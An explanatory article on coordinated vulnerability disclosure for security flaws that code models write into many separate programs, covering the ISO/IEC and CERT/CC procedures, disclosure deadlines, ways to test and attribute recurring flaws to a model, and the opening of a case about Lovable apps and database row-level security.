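# Disclosing a security flaw that a code model repeats across many programs

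## How coordinated disclosure works and what it assumes

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure means reporting a security flaw privately to whoever can fix it, then publishing it once a fix exists or an agreed deadline passes. This is a compromise between publishing immediately, which lets attackers learn of the flaw before anyone can repair it, and never publishing, which leaves users unaware of it and gives suppliers little reason to hurry. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has coordinated such reports since 1988. Its handbook, the *CERT Guide to CVD*, and two international standards describe the practice in the most detail.

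In its simplest form, coordinated disclosure involves one person who finds a flaw, one supplier and one patch. Software written by language models fits that form badly. A model can write the same insecure function for thousands of unconnected customers. Any number of people may then find the flaw, and no single patch reaches every copy.

### An ordinary case

In an invented example, several hundred programs use a small open-source library to unpack zip archives. The library adds each file's name to the destination folder's path and writes the file there without checking where the path leads. An attacker can therefore give a file a name containing repeated "../" steps, each meaning "go up one folder", and overwrite something elsewhere on the machine. Programmers call this type of weakness path traversal.

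The library has a vulnerability, which ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Security techniques — Vulnerability disclosure* (2018) defines as behaviour of a product or service that violates a security policy, written or unwritten. The researcher who notices it is the finder, and she also becomes the reporter when she writes to the library's maintainer. The maintainer is the vendor, even if he is an unpaid volunteer. In *Vendor*, CERT/CC applies the word to individuals and small open-source teams as well as multinational companies. If he does not answer, she can turn to a coordinator, a third party such as CERT/CC that helps finders and vendors contact each other and agree on dates.

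The researcher and the maintainer agree to say nothing in public for some weeks, a period called the embargo. The maintainer writes a patch, a few lines of code that work out where each file in an archive would be extracted and reject any that would land outside the destination folder. The researcher confirms that her malicious archive no longer works. The maintainer then releases version 4.2.1 and publishes an advisory on the same day. In it he names the library, lists the affected versions, tells users to upgrade and credits the researcher. The advisory includes a CVE identifier, a public catalogue number for one vulnerability in a named product. Developers of the dependent programs raise one version number in a list of components and ship their own updates.

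### The stages in the standards

Two standards from the international bodies ISO and IEC cover this work. ISO/IEC 29147, the source of the definition above, covers how a vendor deals with outsiders. ISO/IEC 30111, *Information technology — Security techniques — Vulnerability handling processes* (2019), covers what the vendor does internally between receiving a report and releasing a fix.

Under ISO/IEC 29147, a vendor maintains a way to receive reports, tracks and acknowledges each one, makes a first assessment, investigates further and keeps in touch with the reporter. The only specific item the standard requires in a vendor's published policy is a preferred means of contact. It recommends that the policy also cover what a report should contain, secure channels, scope and recognition for reporters. A disclosure timeline is optional, so the familiar deadlines come from elsewhere. The standard's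 list of what goes into an advisory includes identifiers, affected products, impact, severity, remediation, credit and a revision history. Remediation can be a patch, a configuration change or a workaround that only reduces the danger.

ISO/IEC 30111 sets out six phases of internal handling: preparation, receipt, verification, remediation development, release and post-release. Preparation means having a policy and a responsible team before any report arrives. CERT/CC adapted this sequence in *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, which starts earlier, with the finder, and ends later, with the people who must install the fix, whom it calls deployers and the ISO standards call users. The table compares the two sequences, which match only approximately. Preparation has no counterpart among CERT/CC's phases.

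| CERT/CC phase | Nearest ISO/IEC 30111 phase | Who acts | In the zip library case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | None | Finder | The researcher notices the missing check |
| Reporting | Receipt | Reporter, vendor, sometimes a coordinator | She writes to the maintainer |
| Validation and prioritisation | Verification | Vendor, sometimes a coordinator | He reproduces the attack with a malicious archive |
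| Remediation | Remediation development | Vendor prepares the fix, reporter confirms it | He adds the path check and she tests it |
| Public awareness | Release | Vendor, reporter or coordinator publishes | Version 4.2.1 and the advisory appear |
| Deployment | Post-release, in part | Deployer | Dependent programs upgrade |

The last row is easy to neglect because most of the paperwork ends at publication. Willis (2025), announcing a policy for Google's vulnerability research team Project Zero, pointed out that a flaw is fixed for the end user only when they install the update, not when one company hands a patch to another.

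Both ISO standards are in force and under revision. ISO reviewed the 2018 edition of 29147 in 2024 and confirmed it, but now lists it as "to be revised". The replacement project, ISO/IEC's *Cybersecurity — Vulnerability disclosure processes*, entered the work programme on 8 October 2025. The third edition of 30111, ISO/IEC's *Cybersecurity — Vulnerability handling and disclosure processes*, is a working draft, and ISO/IEC closed a comment period on it on 25 February 2026. The current editions apply to vendors, but the draft of 30111 applies to "anyone involved in handling vulnerabilities", and the new 29147 project to anyone who practises disclosure. The wider scope could cover a company whose model wrote a flaw into somebody else's program, although neither scope statement mentions generated code and the 29147 text still addresses its requirements to vendors.

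Governments have also issued guidance, most recently *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), which the US cybersecurity agency CISA published in July with the National Security Agency and partner bodies in Japan, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. The agencies address it to "suppliers", meaning software manufacturers and online service providers, and ask them to answer a researcher within a set time, such as two to three business days.

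### Default deadlines and the reasons for them

CERT/CC publishes a flaw 45 days after the initial report, whether or not a patch exists. Its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* describes this as a balance between the public's need to know and the vendor's need for time. CERT/CC considers 45 days already "a pretty tough deadline" for a large organisation and doubts that a shorter one would help. It argues against waiting indefinitely because other people find the same flaws and publish them, often with working attack code, and because researchers who see no responsible way to publish feel driven to go public to force the vendor to act.

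CERT/CC may publish before the 45 days are up if a flaw is being actively exploited or poses an especially serious threat, and later if fixing it means changing a technical standard or a core part of an operating system. It may also decline a case altogether.

Under the policy, the disclosure period starts with the initial report, but under CERT/CC's instructions for reporters it starts with the first attempt to contact the vendor. These dates are at most days apart when there is one vendor, but they could be far apart when there are several thousand, some of whom take months to trace.

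The other common deadline is 90 days, which Google's Project Zero did most to popularise. If a vendor produces a fix within that time, Project Zero withholds the technical details for a further 30 days so that users can install it. The team's reasons have changed over the years. An earlier version of the policy kept details private for the full 90 days even when a fix came sooner. According to ITPro's *Google's Project Zero rolls out automatic 90-day disclosures*, its aims were thorough patches and wider adoption by customers, as well as speed. Since mid-2025, Project Zero has also announced the vendor, product and deadline within about a week of each report. The 90-day deadline is still in use. Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* list gives a deadline of 28 January 2027 for flaws reported to Apple on 30 October 2026.

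Disclosure periods vary between organisations. The Zero Day Initiative, which buys vulnerability reports from researchers, allows 120 days. CISA and its partners do not set a number of days and accept a fixed period, a minimum, a maximum or a negotiated starting point. CERT/CC's *Disclosure Timing* says the right length depends on the case, and that cases with more parties and more complex supply chains take longer even when the flaw is simple. Recent pressure has been for shorter periods. One opinion piece, excerpted in OODA Loop's *The 90 Day Disclosure Policy Is Dead*, calls for vendors to patch every critical flaw immediately because language models have cut the time needed to find and exploit flaws.

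All of these deadlines work because they put pressure on a particular organisation that knows the date, can finish a fix before then and would be embarrassed to miss it.

### Code models and the programs they write

A code model is a language model used to write software: it produces source code from a description of what someone wants. A professional developer may use one inside an editor and read the code it produces. An app-building platform, such as Lovable, uses a code model to build a whole application from a description, and often hosts it, for customers who may never look at the code. A generated program is one that a code model wrote, wholly or largely, and that belongs to whoever asked for it.

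Flawed code from a model can enter a program differently from a flawed zip library. A program that uses the library refers to it by name and version number, so its developer can replace the flawed version by changing that number. Suppose instead that a customer asks a code model for a page where users can upload zip files. If the model calls an existing library, any flaw in that library is an ordinary case. But the model may also write a new unpacking function directly in the customer's files and leave out the path check. The finished program then contains no reference to the model. The function may not even match its equivalents in other programs line by line, because the model can vary the names and layout from one request to the next.

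From then on the customer's program is a separate product. Its owner can edit, sell or abandon it, and no version number connects it to anything the model's developer might later release. Retraining the model changes only the code it writes afterward. The owner also meets the usual definition of a vendor. CERT/CC's example of a very small vendor is a student who puts a free app in a mobile app store. A shopkeeper who has a platform build a booking site is in much the same position, though the student, unlike the shopkeeper, probably knows what code the app contains. A platform that hosts the customer's application may be technically able to change it, but it is debatable whether this makes the platform a vendor too.

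A recurring flaw is one insecure way of implementing a function that a code model writes into many separate programs. Each occurrence is an instance. Model repair means stopping the model, or the product built around it, from writing the flaw into new programs. Program repair means removing an instance from an existing program.

### What the standards already allow for

The existing guidance covers more than cases like the zip library. ISO/IEC states that coordination is especially important when several vendors are affected, and that no single fixed process can suit every disclosure. Its definition of a reporter does not imply that the person was the first or only one to find the flaw, so ten people who report the same flaw are all reporters. BSI, the British standards body, distributes a separate report, *Cybersecurity multi party coordinated vulnerability disclosure and handling*, that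 applies the ISO phases to cases with many parties.

CERT/CC's *Multiparty CVD* comes closest to addressing this problem. It distinguishes between vertical and horizontal supply chains. In a vertical supply chain, such as one built on a shared zip library, one vendor develops the fix and many others incorporate it. In a horizontal supply chain, many products contain the same vulnerability because each implemented it independently, so each vendor has to develop its own fix. CERT/CC says this can happen when developers copy insecure code examples from books, websites and tutorials. A flaw that a code model repeats across programs fits that description well, with the model in place of the tutorial.

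CERT/CC has handled such a case, involving Android apps that did not properly check that they were talking to the right server. An attacker on the same network could read or alter their traffic. CERT/CC identified more than 23,000 distinct apps with the flaw and coordinated with thousands of vendors. Its spot checks suggested that many of the apps were vulnerable partly because developers had separately made the same errors, though it did not attribute the whole problem to any one cause.

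So there is a precedent for thousands of separately owned programs, but it is only partly encouraging. App stores list their apps and name a developer for each, so a coordinator can count the apps and contact their developers. Many generated programs are internal tools or small websites that aren't listed anywhere. CERT/CC also calls horizontal cases rare, "luckily", and has treated them as exceptional efforts. If code models produce such cases routinely, the same provisions would have to work as everyday procedure.

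In the 2026 guidance, CISA and its partners also ask a supplier that receives a report to look for other examples of the same class of vulnerability, and to notify senior leadership when a class keeps recurring in its products. This is a sensible and quite demanding request for a company with its own code base. But it covers the supplier's own products, so programs that a model wrote for other people would count only if someone first decided that the model's developer is responsible for them.

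### Five working assumptions

Coordinated disclosure goes smoothly in the ordinary case because several assumptions hold without anyone having to check them. The guidance states some of these assumptions and implies others.

1. Few people know of the flaw during the embargo. This is implied. An embargo and rules on confidentiality make sense only if there is a secret to keep, but no standard promises that there is one. CERT/CC warns that every embargo depends on outsiders who never agreed to it, and CERT/CC's *Independent Discovery* collects estimates of rediscovery, the finding of a flaw by someone independent of its first finder. They run from 2.25% of the vulnerabilities in one set from the Chrome browser to 22% a year for Android flaws in 2015 and 2016. The studies measured different things, so the range is loose, and they concern flaws in particular products. None of them measured a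 flaw that anyone might reproduce by giving a code model the same request.

2. An identifiable vendor owns the flaw. The standards state this, in the form of a definition. For ISO/IEC a vendor is whoever "is responsible for remediating vulnerabilities", and the term can cover a developer, maintainer, supplier, installer or provider. That is generous about who may qualify. It gives little help when two parties each have a plausible claim to be the other's problem, as a model's developer and a program's owner might.

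3. One patch removes the flaw. This is implied, and CERT/CC qualifies it. It writes that a single vendor is "usually" the originator of a patch, and its account of horizontal supply chains deals with the exceptions. Even there, each vendor's patch repairs a product that the vendor maintains and can ship again. With a recurring flaw, model repair and program repair are different jobs, and completing the first does nothing for existing instances.

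4. Users can learn that they are affected and can install the patch. The first half is a stated aim. ISO/IEC 29147 lists giving users enough information to evaluate their risk among the goals of disclosure, and it describes an advisory as explaining, "if possible", how to identify and repair vulnerable systems. The second half is mostly implied, although CERT/CC makes deployment a phase in its own right and observes that every extra step between the author of a fix and the owner of a device lowers the chance that the fix arrives in time. In practice a user compares the product name and version in the advisory with what is installed. The shopkeeper with the booking site has no version to compare, and may not know that the site unpacks zip files at all.

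5. Publication helps defenders more than attackers. The standards state this as a purpose and make no claim that it always holds. ISO/IEC gives the goal of disclosure as reducing the risk from exploitation. CERT/CC, in *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, is more guarded: telling the public about a problem without offering a specific remedy can hand the advantage to an adversary until the remedy arrives. Its own policy still publishes at 45 days with no patch, on the view that prolonged silence usually turns out worse.

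The fifth assumption depends heavily on the third and fourth. An advisory helps defenders more than attackers if defenders can act on it first, which requires a fix and a way for affected people to know they are affected. When both are missing, the usual argument for a deadline is much weaker. A failure of the first assumption is instead a reason to publish, because secrecy protects nobody when attackers can find the flaw themselves. A recurring flaw may well cause both kinds of failure at once.

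## Showing that the flaw comes from the model and not from one program

This kind of disclosure is needed only if the model repeats the flaw. Suppose a researcher tests the shopkeeper's booking site and finds that its upload page extracts zip files without checking their paths. The platform that built the site says publicly which code model it uses. So far, she has found a vulnerability in one small program, and she can report it to the shopkeeper as usual. The model may have left out the same check for thousands of other customers. But the flaw may instead come from old code that the shopkeeper pasted into his request, or from a freelancer's later edits to the site.

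She can find out by asking the model to write the function many more times and counting how often the check is missing. The experiment is easy to run, and the main difficulty is deciding what to vary and what to count.

### Running the test

To count the programs that have the flaw, the researcher needs a definition that two people would apply in the same way. "Writes a file outside the destination folder when given this archive" is specific enough, because anyone can run the program on the archive and check, while "unsafe zip handling" is too loose. The researcher also needs to test each program on a harmless archive to confirm that it unpacks files, because a program that does nothing would pass the first test.

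In *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026) used both kinds of test. They took 119 small programming tasks from the CWEval benchmark, left out any instruction to write secure code, and collected 100 attempts at each task from each of 32 models, or 380,800 programs. They ran each program once on ordinary input and once on input crafted to trigger a particular weakness. If p programs work and b of those also pass the security test, the share of working programs with the flaw is (p − b) ÷ p. The denominator of a recurrence rate should likewise be the number of programs that contain the function and work.

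The researcher should generate each program in a new session. If she asks for fifty versions in one conversation, the later ones may copy the earlier ones. She should also leave security out of her requests, since the shopkeeper presumably didn't mention it.

The requests themselves need to differ. *From Retrieved Evidence to Security Outcomes* (2026) has a layout she could copy on a smaller scale. It covers 12 security functions in Java, with three wordings of each task and 30 generations per wording, for a total of 1,080 programs for each model and test condition. She should also vary the type of application. A booking site, a homework portal and a tool for restoring backups may all have to unpack an archive, but the code around that function will be quite different.

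She also has to identify the exact model version, and a brand name on the platform's website isn't enough. Santos de Moura and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro again wrote code that runs a user's input as a program, a weakness that had almost disappeared in Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5.6 Luna was less secure than the older GPT-5 mini on most of the 16 weakness types they examined closely. A result for one version is therefore weak evidence about the next. Even a careful tester can be unsure which version answered. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, requested DeepSeek V3.2 through the general name "deepseek-chat", but response data from the same period carried the identifier of a later model, V4 Flash. The researcher should save the identifier returned with each response, along with the date.

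An app-building platform usually adds its own instructions and templates to what the model receives, and these may contribute to the flaw. Requests made through the platform show what customers receive, while the same requests sent directly to the model show whether the flaw appears without those additions. If the researcher can run only one of these tests, the report should name the product she tested and leave open how much the model itself contributes to the flaw.

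When a flaw has no convenient attack input, the researcher will have to use a scanner, a tool that searches source code for known insecure patterns. Scanners miss real flaws and also report false ones. In one case that Santos de Moura and colleagues cite, a scanner found the targeted weakness in 18.46% of a set of generated programs, while people reading the same code found it in 73.84%. For *Security issues in vibe-coded web applications* (2025), a researcher at the security company Invicti scanned more than 20,000 generated applications, checked a few dozen of the most serious alerts by hand, and found that only a handful were real. A person therefore has to read a random sample of the flagged programs and some of the unflagged ones.

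### Four possible causes

A high count shows that the flaw recurs under the conditions of the test, but not why it recurs. The cause may be the model's own tendency, the prompt, the default behaviour of a library or framework, an insecure example common in the training data, or a combination of these.

One CWEval task, which asks for a function that extracts an archive, is close to the booking site's problem and distinguishes some of these. The prompt for C and C++ included an example of extraction with no path check, and the models reproduced it. In Python, they called the library's extraction function without the option that filters paths. Go had neither an unsafe example nor a ready-made function, and the models mostly wrote their own check. The weakness is still common. Among the newest models that Santos de Moura and colleagues tested, all but GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro left it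 in at least half of their working programs.

To test whether the prompt causes the flaw, the researcher can remove anything that suggests a particular implementation, such as sample code, imports, or function names. The CWEval tasks on reading YAML, a format for configuration files, show how much an import can affect the code a model writes. The Python prompt imported a loader that can execute code hidden in the file, and 80% of the working programs were flawed. About one in five of the samples the team inspected called the safe loader instead, and all of those were secure.

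Changing the language or library can reveal whether a library's default contributes to the flaw. JavaScript's YAML loader is safe by default, and none of the working JavaScript programs had the flaw. Results for signed login tokens also varied by language. A program is insecure if it checks a token's signature but accepts any signing method. This flaw appeared in 73% of working programs in Go, 71% in C and only 4% in Python, whose library won't decode a token unless the code names the method. When a default causes the flaw, the flaw partly belongs to a library with a maintainer and version numbers, so some of the ordinary disclosure procedure applies.

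It is harder to show that a flaw comes from common training examples. Debug mode is a likely case. It makes a web application print its internal details when something goes wrong, which helps both developers and intruders. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026) attributes 381 instances, or 38.3% of all the vulnerabilities found, to exposed information, nearly all of it from debug mode or printed error traces. Some of the programs had a comment telling the reader to turn debug mode off in production. Flask, a popular Python web framework, leaves debug mode off by default, so the framework's default does not explain the flaw. Code that turns debug mode on and then warns against it closely resembles a tutorial, so the model may have learned the pattern from tutorials.

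Once the prompt and the library have been ruled out, the best evidence that a flaw comes from the model is a second model that behaves differently on the same requests. For XPath injection, in which a user's input changes the meaning of a query on an XML document, OpenAI's newest models had solved the problem, while the DeepSeek and Google flagships left most of their working programs open to it. The tasks and languages were identical, so the difference must come from the models. Log injection, which lets an attacker forge entries in a program's log, showed no such contrast, because nearly every model wrote it nearly every time. *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (2026) likewise describes mostly the same weaknesses in code from three different models, so any test meant to attribute a flaw to one model needs to include a second.

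A researcher outside the company can't read the training data, so she can't fully tell whether the flaw is the model's own habit or copied from a common example. This matters fairly little for the report, because either way the flaw is a property of the trained model, and only a change to the model or its product will stop new instances. If she finds the same lines in a widely read tutorial, she should include them in the report, since other models have probably learned from that tutorial too.

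### The Feature-Security Table study

Kordonsky, Levi and colleagues (2026) made the most direct measurement of recurrence in whole applications. They tested whether a web application's visible features and the name of the model that wrote it are enough to predict what a scanner will find in its hidden server code. If so, many of the findings can't be accidents of single programs.

Six models wrote 1,050 programs: GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, Composer from the code editor company Cursor, and xAI's Grok Code. Newer models have come out since, including GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.7 Flash in the summer of 2026, so the scores below belong to an earlier generation. Of the programs, 900 came from WebGenBench, a benchmark of requests for web applications, and 150 from E2EDev, whose programs are smaller. The WebGenBench requests covered online shops, internal tools, social media,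 blogs and dashboards. In each of these five domains, the team used five tasks to build their table, wording each in five ways, and kept five other tasks for testing. That makes 125 programs per model for building the table and 25 for testing. The total cost was $419.40, which an individual finder could afford.

Two scanners, CodeQL and Semgrep, then examined the server code. Software matched each finding to one of 59 features, which are actions a user can see, such as logging in or uploading a file. Each pair (f, v) combines a feature with a scanner rule, such as "upload a file" with "path injection", and counts once per program. The Feature-Security Table lists the rules that accompany each feature for one model. It ranks them by how much more often they occur with that feature than in general, and marks down rules that appear under many other features. A pair had to occur at least three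 times to be included.

Kordonsky and colleagues define four measures of recurrence, three of which rest on the same fraction. For any group of programs G:

Rec(G) = (pairs found in at least two programs of G) ÷ (pairs found in at least one program of G)

- Feature recurrence takes all programs that have a feature f, counts only the pairs involving f, and averages the result over features: FVR = mean over f of Rec(G_f).
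- Rephrasing persistence takes the five programs written from five wordings of one task p and averages over tasks: RVP = mean over p of Rec(G_p).
- Domain recurrence takes all programs in a domain d, such as online shops, and averages over domains: DVR = mean over d of Rec(G_d).
- Cross-domain transfer is the share of a domain's pairs that also occur somewhere outside it. If V_d is the set of pairs found in domain d and V_¬d the set found in all the others, CDT = mean over d of |V_d ∩ V_¬d| ÷ |V_d|.

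The last column of the table gives the share of test programs for which at least one predicted rule matched a real scanner finding.

| Model | Feature recurrence (%) | Rephrasing persistence (%) | Domain recurrence (%) | Cross-domain transfer (%) | Test programs with a correct prediction, CodeQL / Semgrep (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 37.5 | 23.2 | 33.9 | 42.3 | 84 / 86 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 35.4 | 21.4 | 31.8 | 53.6 | 85 / 88 |
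| Gemini 3 Pro | 51.2 | 25.1 | 41.4 | 58.7 | 76 / 84 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 44.3 | 29.8 | 36.1 | 52.8 | 60 / 75 |
| Composer | 43.9 | 35.5 | 46.4 | 57.3 | 78 / 82 |
| Grok Code | 31.4 | 12.0 | 27.9 | 57.3 | 77 / 73 |

In the recurrence scores, a pair that turns up in two programs counts as much as one that turns up in all of them. Gemini 3 Pro's 51.2% means that, on average over features, about half of the distinct findings attached to a feature appeared more than once, not that half of its programs share a flaw. A disclosure report needs the share of programs with a given function that have the flaw, and none of the four measures gives that rate.

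Rephrasing persistence is the lowest score for every model. Of the pairs that appeared under any of five wordings, between 12% and 36% appeared under more than one, which is a good reason for a finder not to rely on a single prompt. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because one paraphrase in the team's published example drops two features that the original prompt asked for, and a program can't repeat a flaw in a feature it doesn't have.

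Cross-domain transfer exceeds domain recurrence for all six models, by about 17 points on average. Kordonsky and colleagues take this as a sign of coding habits that belong to the model and not to a type of application. They may well be right, but part of the gap follows from how the scores are defined. A pair from the online shops can find a match in any of four other domains for the transfer score, but only among the shops for the domain score. For GPT-5.2, domain recurrence is higher than cross-domain transfer in two of the five domains.

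The prediction test is stronger evidence because it uses programs that were not used to build the table. The predictions were short, averaging 4.86 CodeQL rules or 8.03 Semgrep rules per program. They did nearly as well when the table contained nothing from the test program's own domain, with model averages ranging from 57% to 81% under CodeQL. But each domain had at most five test programs per model, so the perfect scores that several models reached in single domains are weak evidence. Results were also weaker on the smaller E2EDev programs, which average 2.5 recognisable features, than on the others, which average 8.6.

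To see how much of this was luck, the team compared the table's predictions with lists of the same number of rules, drawn at random from those the table could have predicted. The table made at least one correct prediction for 69.4% of all the WebGenBench test programs under CodeQL and 72.5% under Semgrep, compared with about 10% and 20% for the random lists. The advantage did not depend only on a few very common rules. When the team removed the three most frequent ones, the table's figure under Semgrep was still 63.6%, against 18.3% for the random lists.

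A further comparison matters more for attributing flaws to a particular model. The team looked up each program in a different model's table. Under Semgrep, coverage, the share of actual findings that the table predicted, fell by an average of 16.4 points. On the simpler measure of at least one correct prediction, Grok Code had the largest drop, at 25.7 points. The models therefore have distinct profiles, but coverage fell only by a factor of 1.36, so the wrong table still gave nearly three-quarters of the original coverage. Much of what the tables capture is common to several models, or perhaps to web applications in general. Some of the shared pattern could also come from Cursor's editor, which all six models used.

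A correct prediction here means only that the scanner raised an alert of the expected type. The flagged code may or may not be exploitable. When the team audited a random sample by hand, 82% of CodeQL's alerts and 74% of Semgrep's were real insecure patterns, which is far better than Invicti's experience with its most serious alerts. The remaining false alarms are a particular problem in a study of repetition. If a model keeps writing the same harmless code and the scanner keeps flagging it by mistake, the false alarm recurs just as a real flaw would, so repetition can't replace the manual check.

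### Repeated package names and secrets

Some repeated outputs are easier to verify because they are exact strings, such as package names. Python and JavaScript programs fetch most of their packages of reusable code by name from public registries, where anyone can register an unused name. When a model generates the name of a package that doesn't exist, an attacker can register a package under that name and wait for programs to install it. The attack is only worthwhile if the model generates the same name repeatedly.

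In *We Have a Package for You!* (2024), Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages that commercial models named and 21.7% of those that open-source models named did not exist. The team then reran 500 prompts that had produced an invented name, ten times each. According to IT Brew's *why software developers need to watch out for package hallucinations* (2025), 43% of the invented names came back in all ten runs.

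That figure comes from prompts that had already produced an error once, so it measures how often a known error recurs rather than how common such errors are. Likewise, the researcher is running her test because the booking site was flawed, so she should leave that program out of her count.

Churilov repeated the experiment in April 2026 on five newer models, with one generation for each of almost 40,000 prompts. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of package mentions were invented, and all five models invented the same 104 names. Earlier versions of the paper gave higher numbers. In November Churilov checked every name against the live registries and found that many were not invented. Some packages had existed all along, and in other cases the code was correct but the module had a different name from its package. The corrections lowered every model's rate by about a fifth and cut the list of shared names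 from 127 to 104. Even a count of exact strings therefore needs checking, though this is quicker than reading code.

The choice of denominator also affected the ranking. Of the five models, GPT-5.4-mini had the highest rate of invented packages per package mentioned, but the lowest per generation. It declined or returned no usable code for 31.5% of the prompts, which lowered its per-generation rate.

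Default secrets are a second example, and closer to the usual idea of a vulnerability. Many web applications sign their login tokens with a secret string, which gives no protection if outsiders know it. Invicti generated 20,656 web applications with a range of models and found the same placeholder string in 1,182 of them, or 5.7%. The strings that recurred most seemed to differ from model to model, as did the default usernames and passwords. Invicti sells a scanner that now looks for these strings, so it has an interest in the problem, but it has published the applications and anyone can repeat the count. Invicti's explanation that the models picked up the strings from training code is plausible, but the company did not test it. The count also does not show how many owners would have replaced the string before putting the site online.

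### Flaws in the code that a model sees

The flaw might still come from the shopkeeper's project. If the project already contained insecure code, the model might have imitated it.

As part of a survey of 149 papers on code models and security, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, tested whether models copy flaws from the code they are shown. They chose 200 vulnerable functions, covering 75 types of weakness, each with a repaired version, and gave both versions to six models with identical instructions. The difference in vulnerable output was between 1.0% and 5.5% depending on the model, and was not statistically significant for any of them. On average, a model produced about 48 flaws only after seeing the vulnerable code and about 31 only after seeing the repaired code, which leans towards copying but not by enough to rule out chance. Telling the models to imitate the example's style or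 pattern made no consistent difference, and showing them secure code didn't help.

This supports the idea that recurring flaws come mostly from what a model has learned, but it seems to conflict with the CWEval results, where the models plainly reproduced an unsafe extraction example and used an unsafe loader because the prompt imported it. The set-ups may explain the difference. A vulnerable function and its repaired version often differ by only a line or two, whereas the CWEval prompts gave the model a specific tool for the task. Wu and colleagues used only 200 functions, so they could also have missed a small effect. Nearby flawed code is probably a weaker influence than an import or a worked example, but neither result justifies skipping the check. The researcher should record everything in the model's context and run her main test without any of the shopkeeper's files.

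### How much fifty generations can show

Suppose she writes fifty different requests for applications that have to unpack an archive, and runs each once. All fifty programs work on the harmless archive, but twenty write a file outside the destination folder when given the malicious one. The recurrence rate in her sample is 20 ÷ 50, or 40%.

Another fifty requests would give a slightly different number, so the report should include a range. Churilov used Wilson intervals for this purpose, and they suit small samples well. With p for the observed share, n for the number of programs and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the limits are

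(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

For p = 0.4 and n = 50, this gives about 28% to 54%. The range is wide, but it is good enough for deciding whether to act. Even at the lower end, the model leaves out the check in more than a quarter of the programs that need it, and the difference between 35% and 45% is unlikely to change anyone's decision.

The formula assumes that the fifty programs are drawn independently from the population she wants to describe, which is programs written in response to all sorts of requests. Fifty runs of one prompt don't meet that condition. She can use them to estimate precisely how often that prompt produces the flaw, but they tell her almost nothing about other prompts. If the wording leads the model to use an unsafe function, she might see the flaw 45 times out of 50 and then never see it with a different wording. Temperature, the setting that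 controls how random the output is, also matters. At or near zero, the fifty programs may be practically identical.

Designs that run several prompts several times each lose some information in the same way. Statisticians estimate the loss with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per prompt and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same prompt. With ten prompts, five runs of each and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 3. The fifty programs give about as much information as 17 independent ones, and the interval around 40% widens to roughly 21% to 63%.

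Repeated runs are still useful because they show whether the prompt matters. Twenty flawed programs could come from two failures in each of ten prompts, which would point to the model. They could also come from four prompts that produced the flaw every time and six that never did, and then the researcher should compare the wordings before she attributes the flaw to the model. The total is the same in both cases, so she needs to report the count for each prompt. Santos de Moura and colleagues ran 100 generations per task, but they covered several weakness types with only one or two tasks. They treat those results as observations about the tasks rather than general claims about the weakness.

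The 40% is also not an estimate of how many existing programs are flawed, because real customers ask for different things in different proportions, some edit the result, and many use other versions of the model.

### What the report must contain

A report of an ordinary vulnerability names a product and a version and explains how to reproduce the problem. For a recurring flaw, the recipient has to be able to reproduce a rate. The report therefore needs:

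- the function, the insecure behaviour and its CWE class, with the test input that reveals it;
- the model identifier as returned with the responses, the dates, the settings, and the name of any platform or editor that stood between the researcher and the model;
- every prompt in full, including any files, imports or examples that went with it;
- the number of generations for each prompt, and how many of them were refusals, did not work, worked safely, or worked and had the flaw;
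- the recurrence rate with its interval, and a statement of what the denominator includes;
- how the researcher confirmed the flaw, and if she used a scanner, how many alerts a person checked and how many were false;
- the results of changing the prompt, the library and the model, with her view of the likely cause;
- the generated programs themselves, or at least the flawed functions.

A developer can withdraw a model within months, while the programs it wrote stay in use. Nobody can then run the test again, so the saved programs may be the only lasting evidence. Google no longer serves Gemini 1.5 Pro or Gemini 1.5 Flash, for example, and Santos de Moura and colleagues could include those models only because the benchmark's creators had kept their data.

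The shopkeeper's site belongs in a separate report addressed to him. The report on the model can mention that the flaw was first found in a live application, but it doesn't need to identify the application.

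## Deciding who should receive the report

The report on the booking site goes to the shopkeeper, but the report on the model, which gives the flaw's recurrence rate as 40%, has no obvious recipient. Several parties could act on it: the model's developer, the platform that used the model to build the site, the supplier of a database or framework that the generated code relies on, and the owners of the affected programs.

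### What each candidate can do

| Candidate | What it can change | Whom it can reach | What it usually accepts responsibility for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The model, and so the code it writes afterwards | Platforms and developers who pay for the model, but seldom the owners of finished programs | Its own systems; some developers take reports about model output separately |
| App-building platform | Its instructions to the model, its templates, its checks before publication, and sometimes the programs it hosts | All its own customers | Its own product and infrastructure |
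| Database or framework supplier | Default settings, warnings and documentation | Account holders, if it runs a hosted service; otherwise whoever reads its release notes | Flaws in its own product |
| Program owner | One program | The people who use that program | Everything in the program, at least on paper |

The model's developer can change what thousands of future customers receive, but it may never learn that the booking site exists, because it sells to the platform, which sells to the shopkeeper. The shopkeeper knows best what his site is supposed to do and can have it repaired today, but he cannot influence the next customer's site. The platform has the shopkeeper's email address and writes the instructions that accompany his request to the model. If it hosts the site, it may also be able to alter or suspend it.

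### The Lovable case

In 2025, two employees of a rival company faced this choice with Lovable, a Swedish app-building platform. The flaw concerned access to the data that Lovable's apps stored.

At the time, Lovable's customers connected their apps to databases hosted by Supabase, a separate company. A visitor's browser queried the database directly, without the server code that many web applications use to decide which records to return. The browser used a key that every visitor received. The key is public by design, which is safe only if the database itself checks what each visitor may see.

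Row-level security does that checking with rules attached to a table, which the database applies to each row before returning or changing it. On the booking site, a rule might be "return a booking only if its customer number matches the logged-in customer's". A customer who asks for all bookings then gets only their own. If the table has no rule, or one that is true for everybody, the same request returns every customer's bookings.

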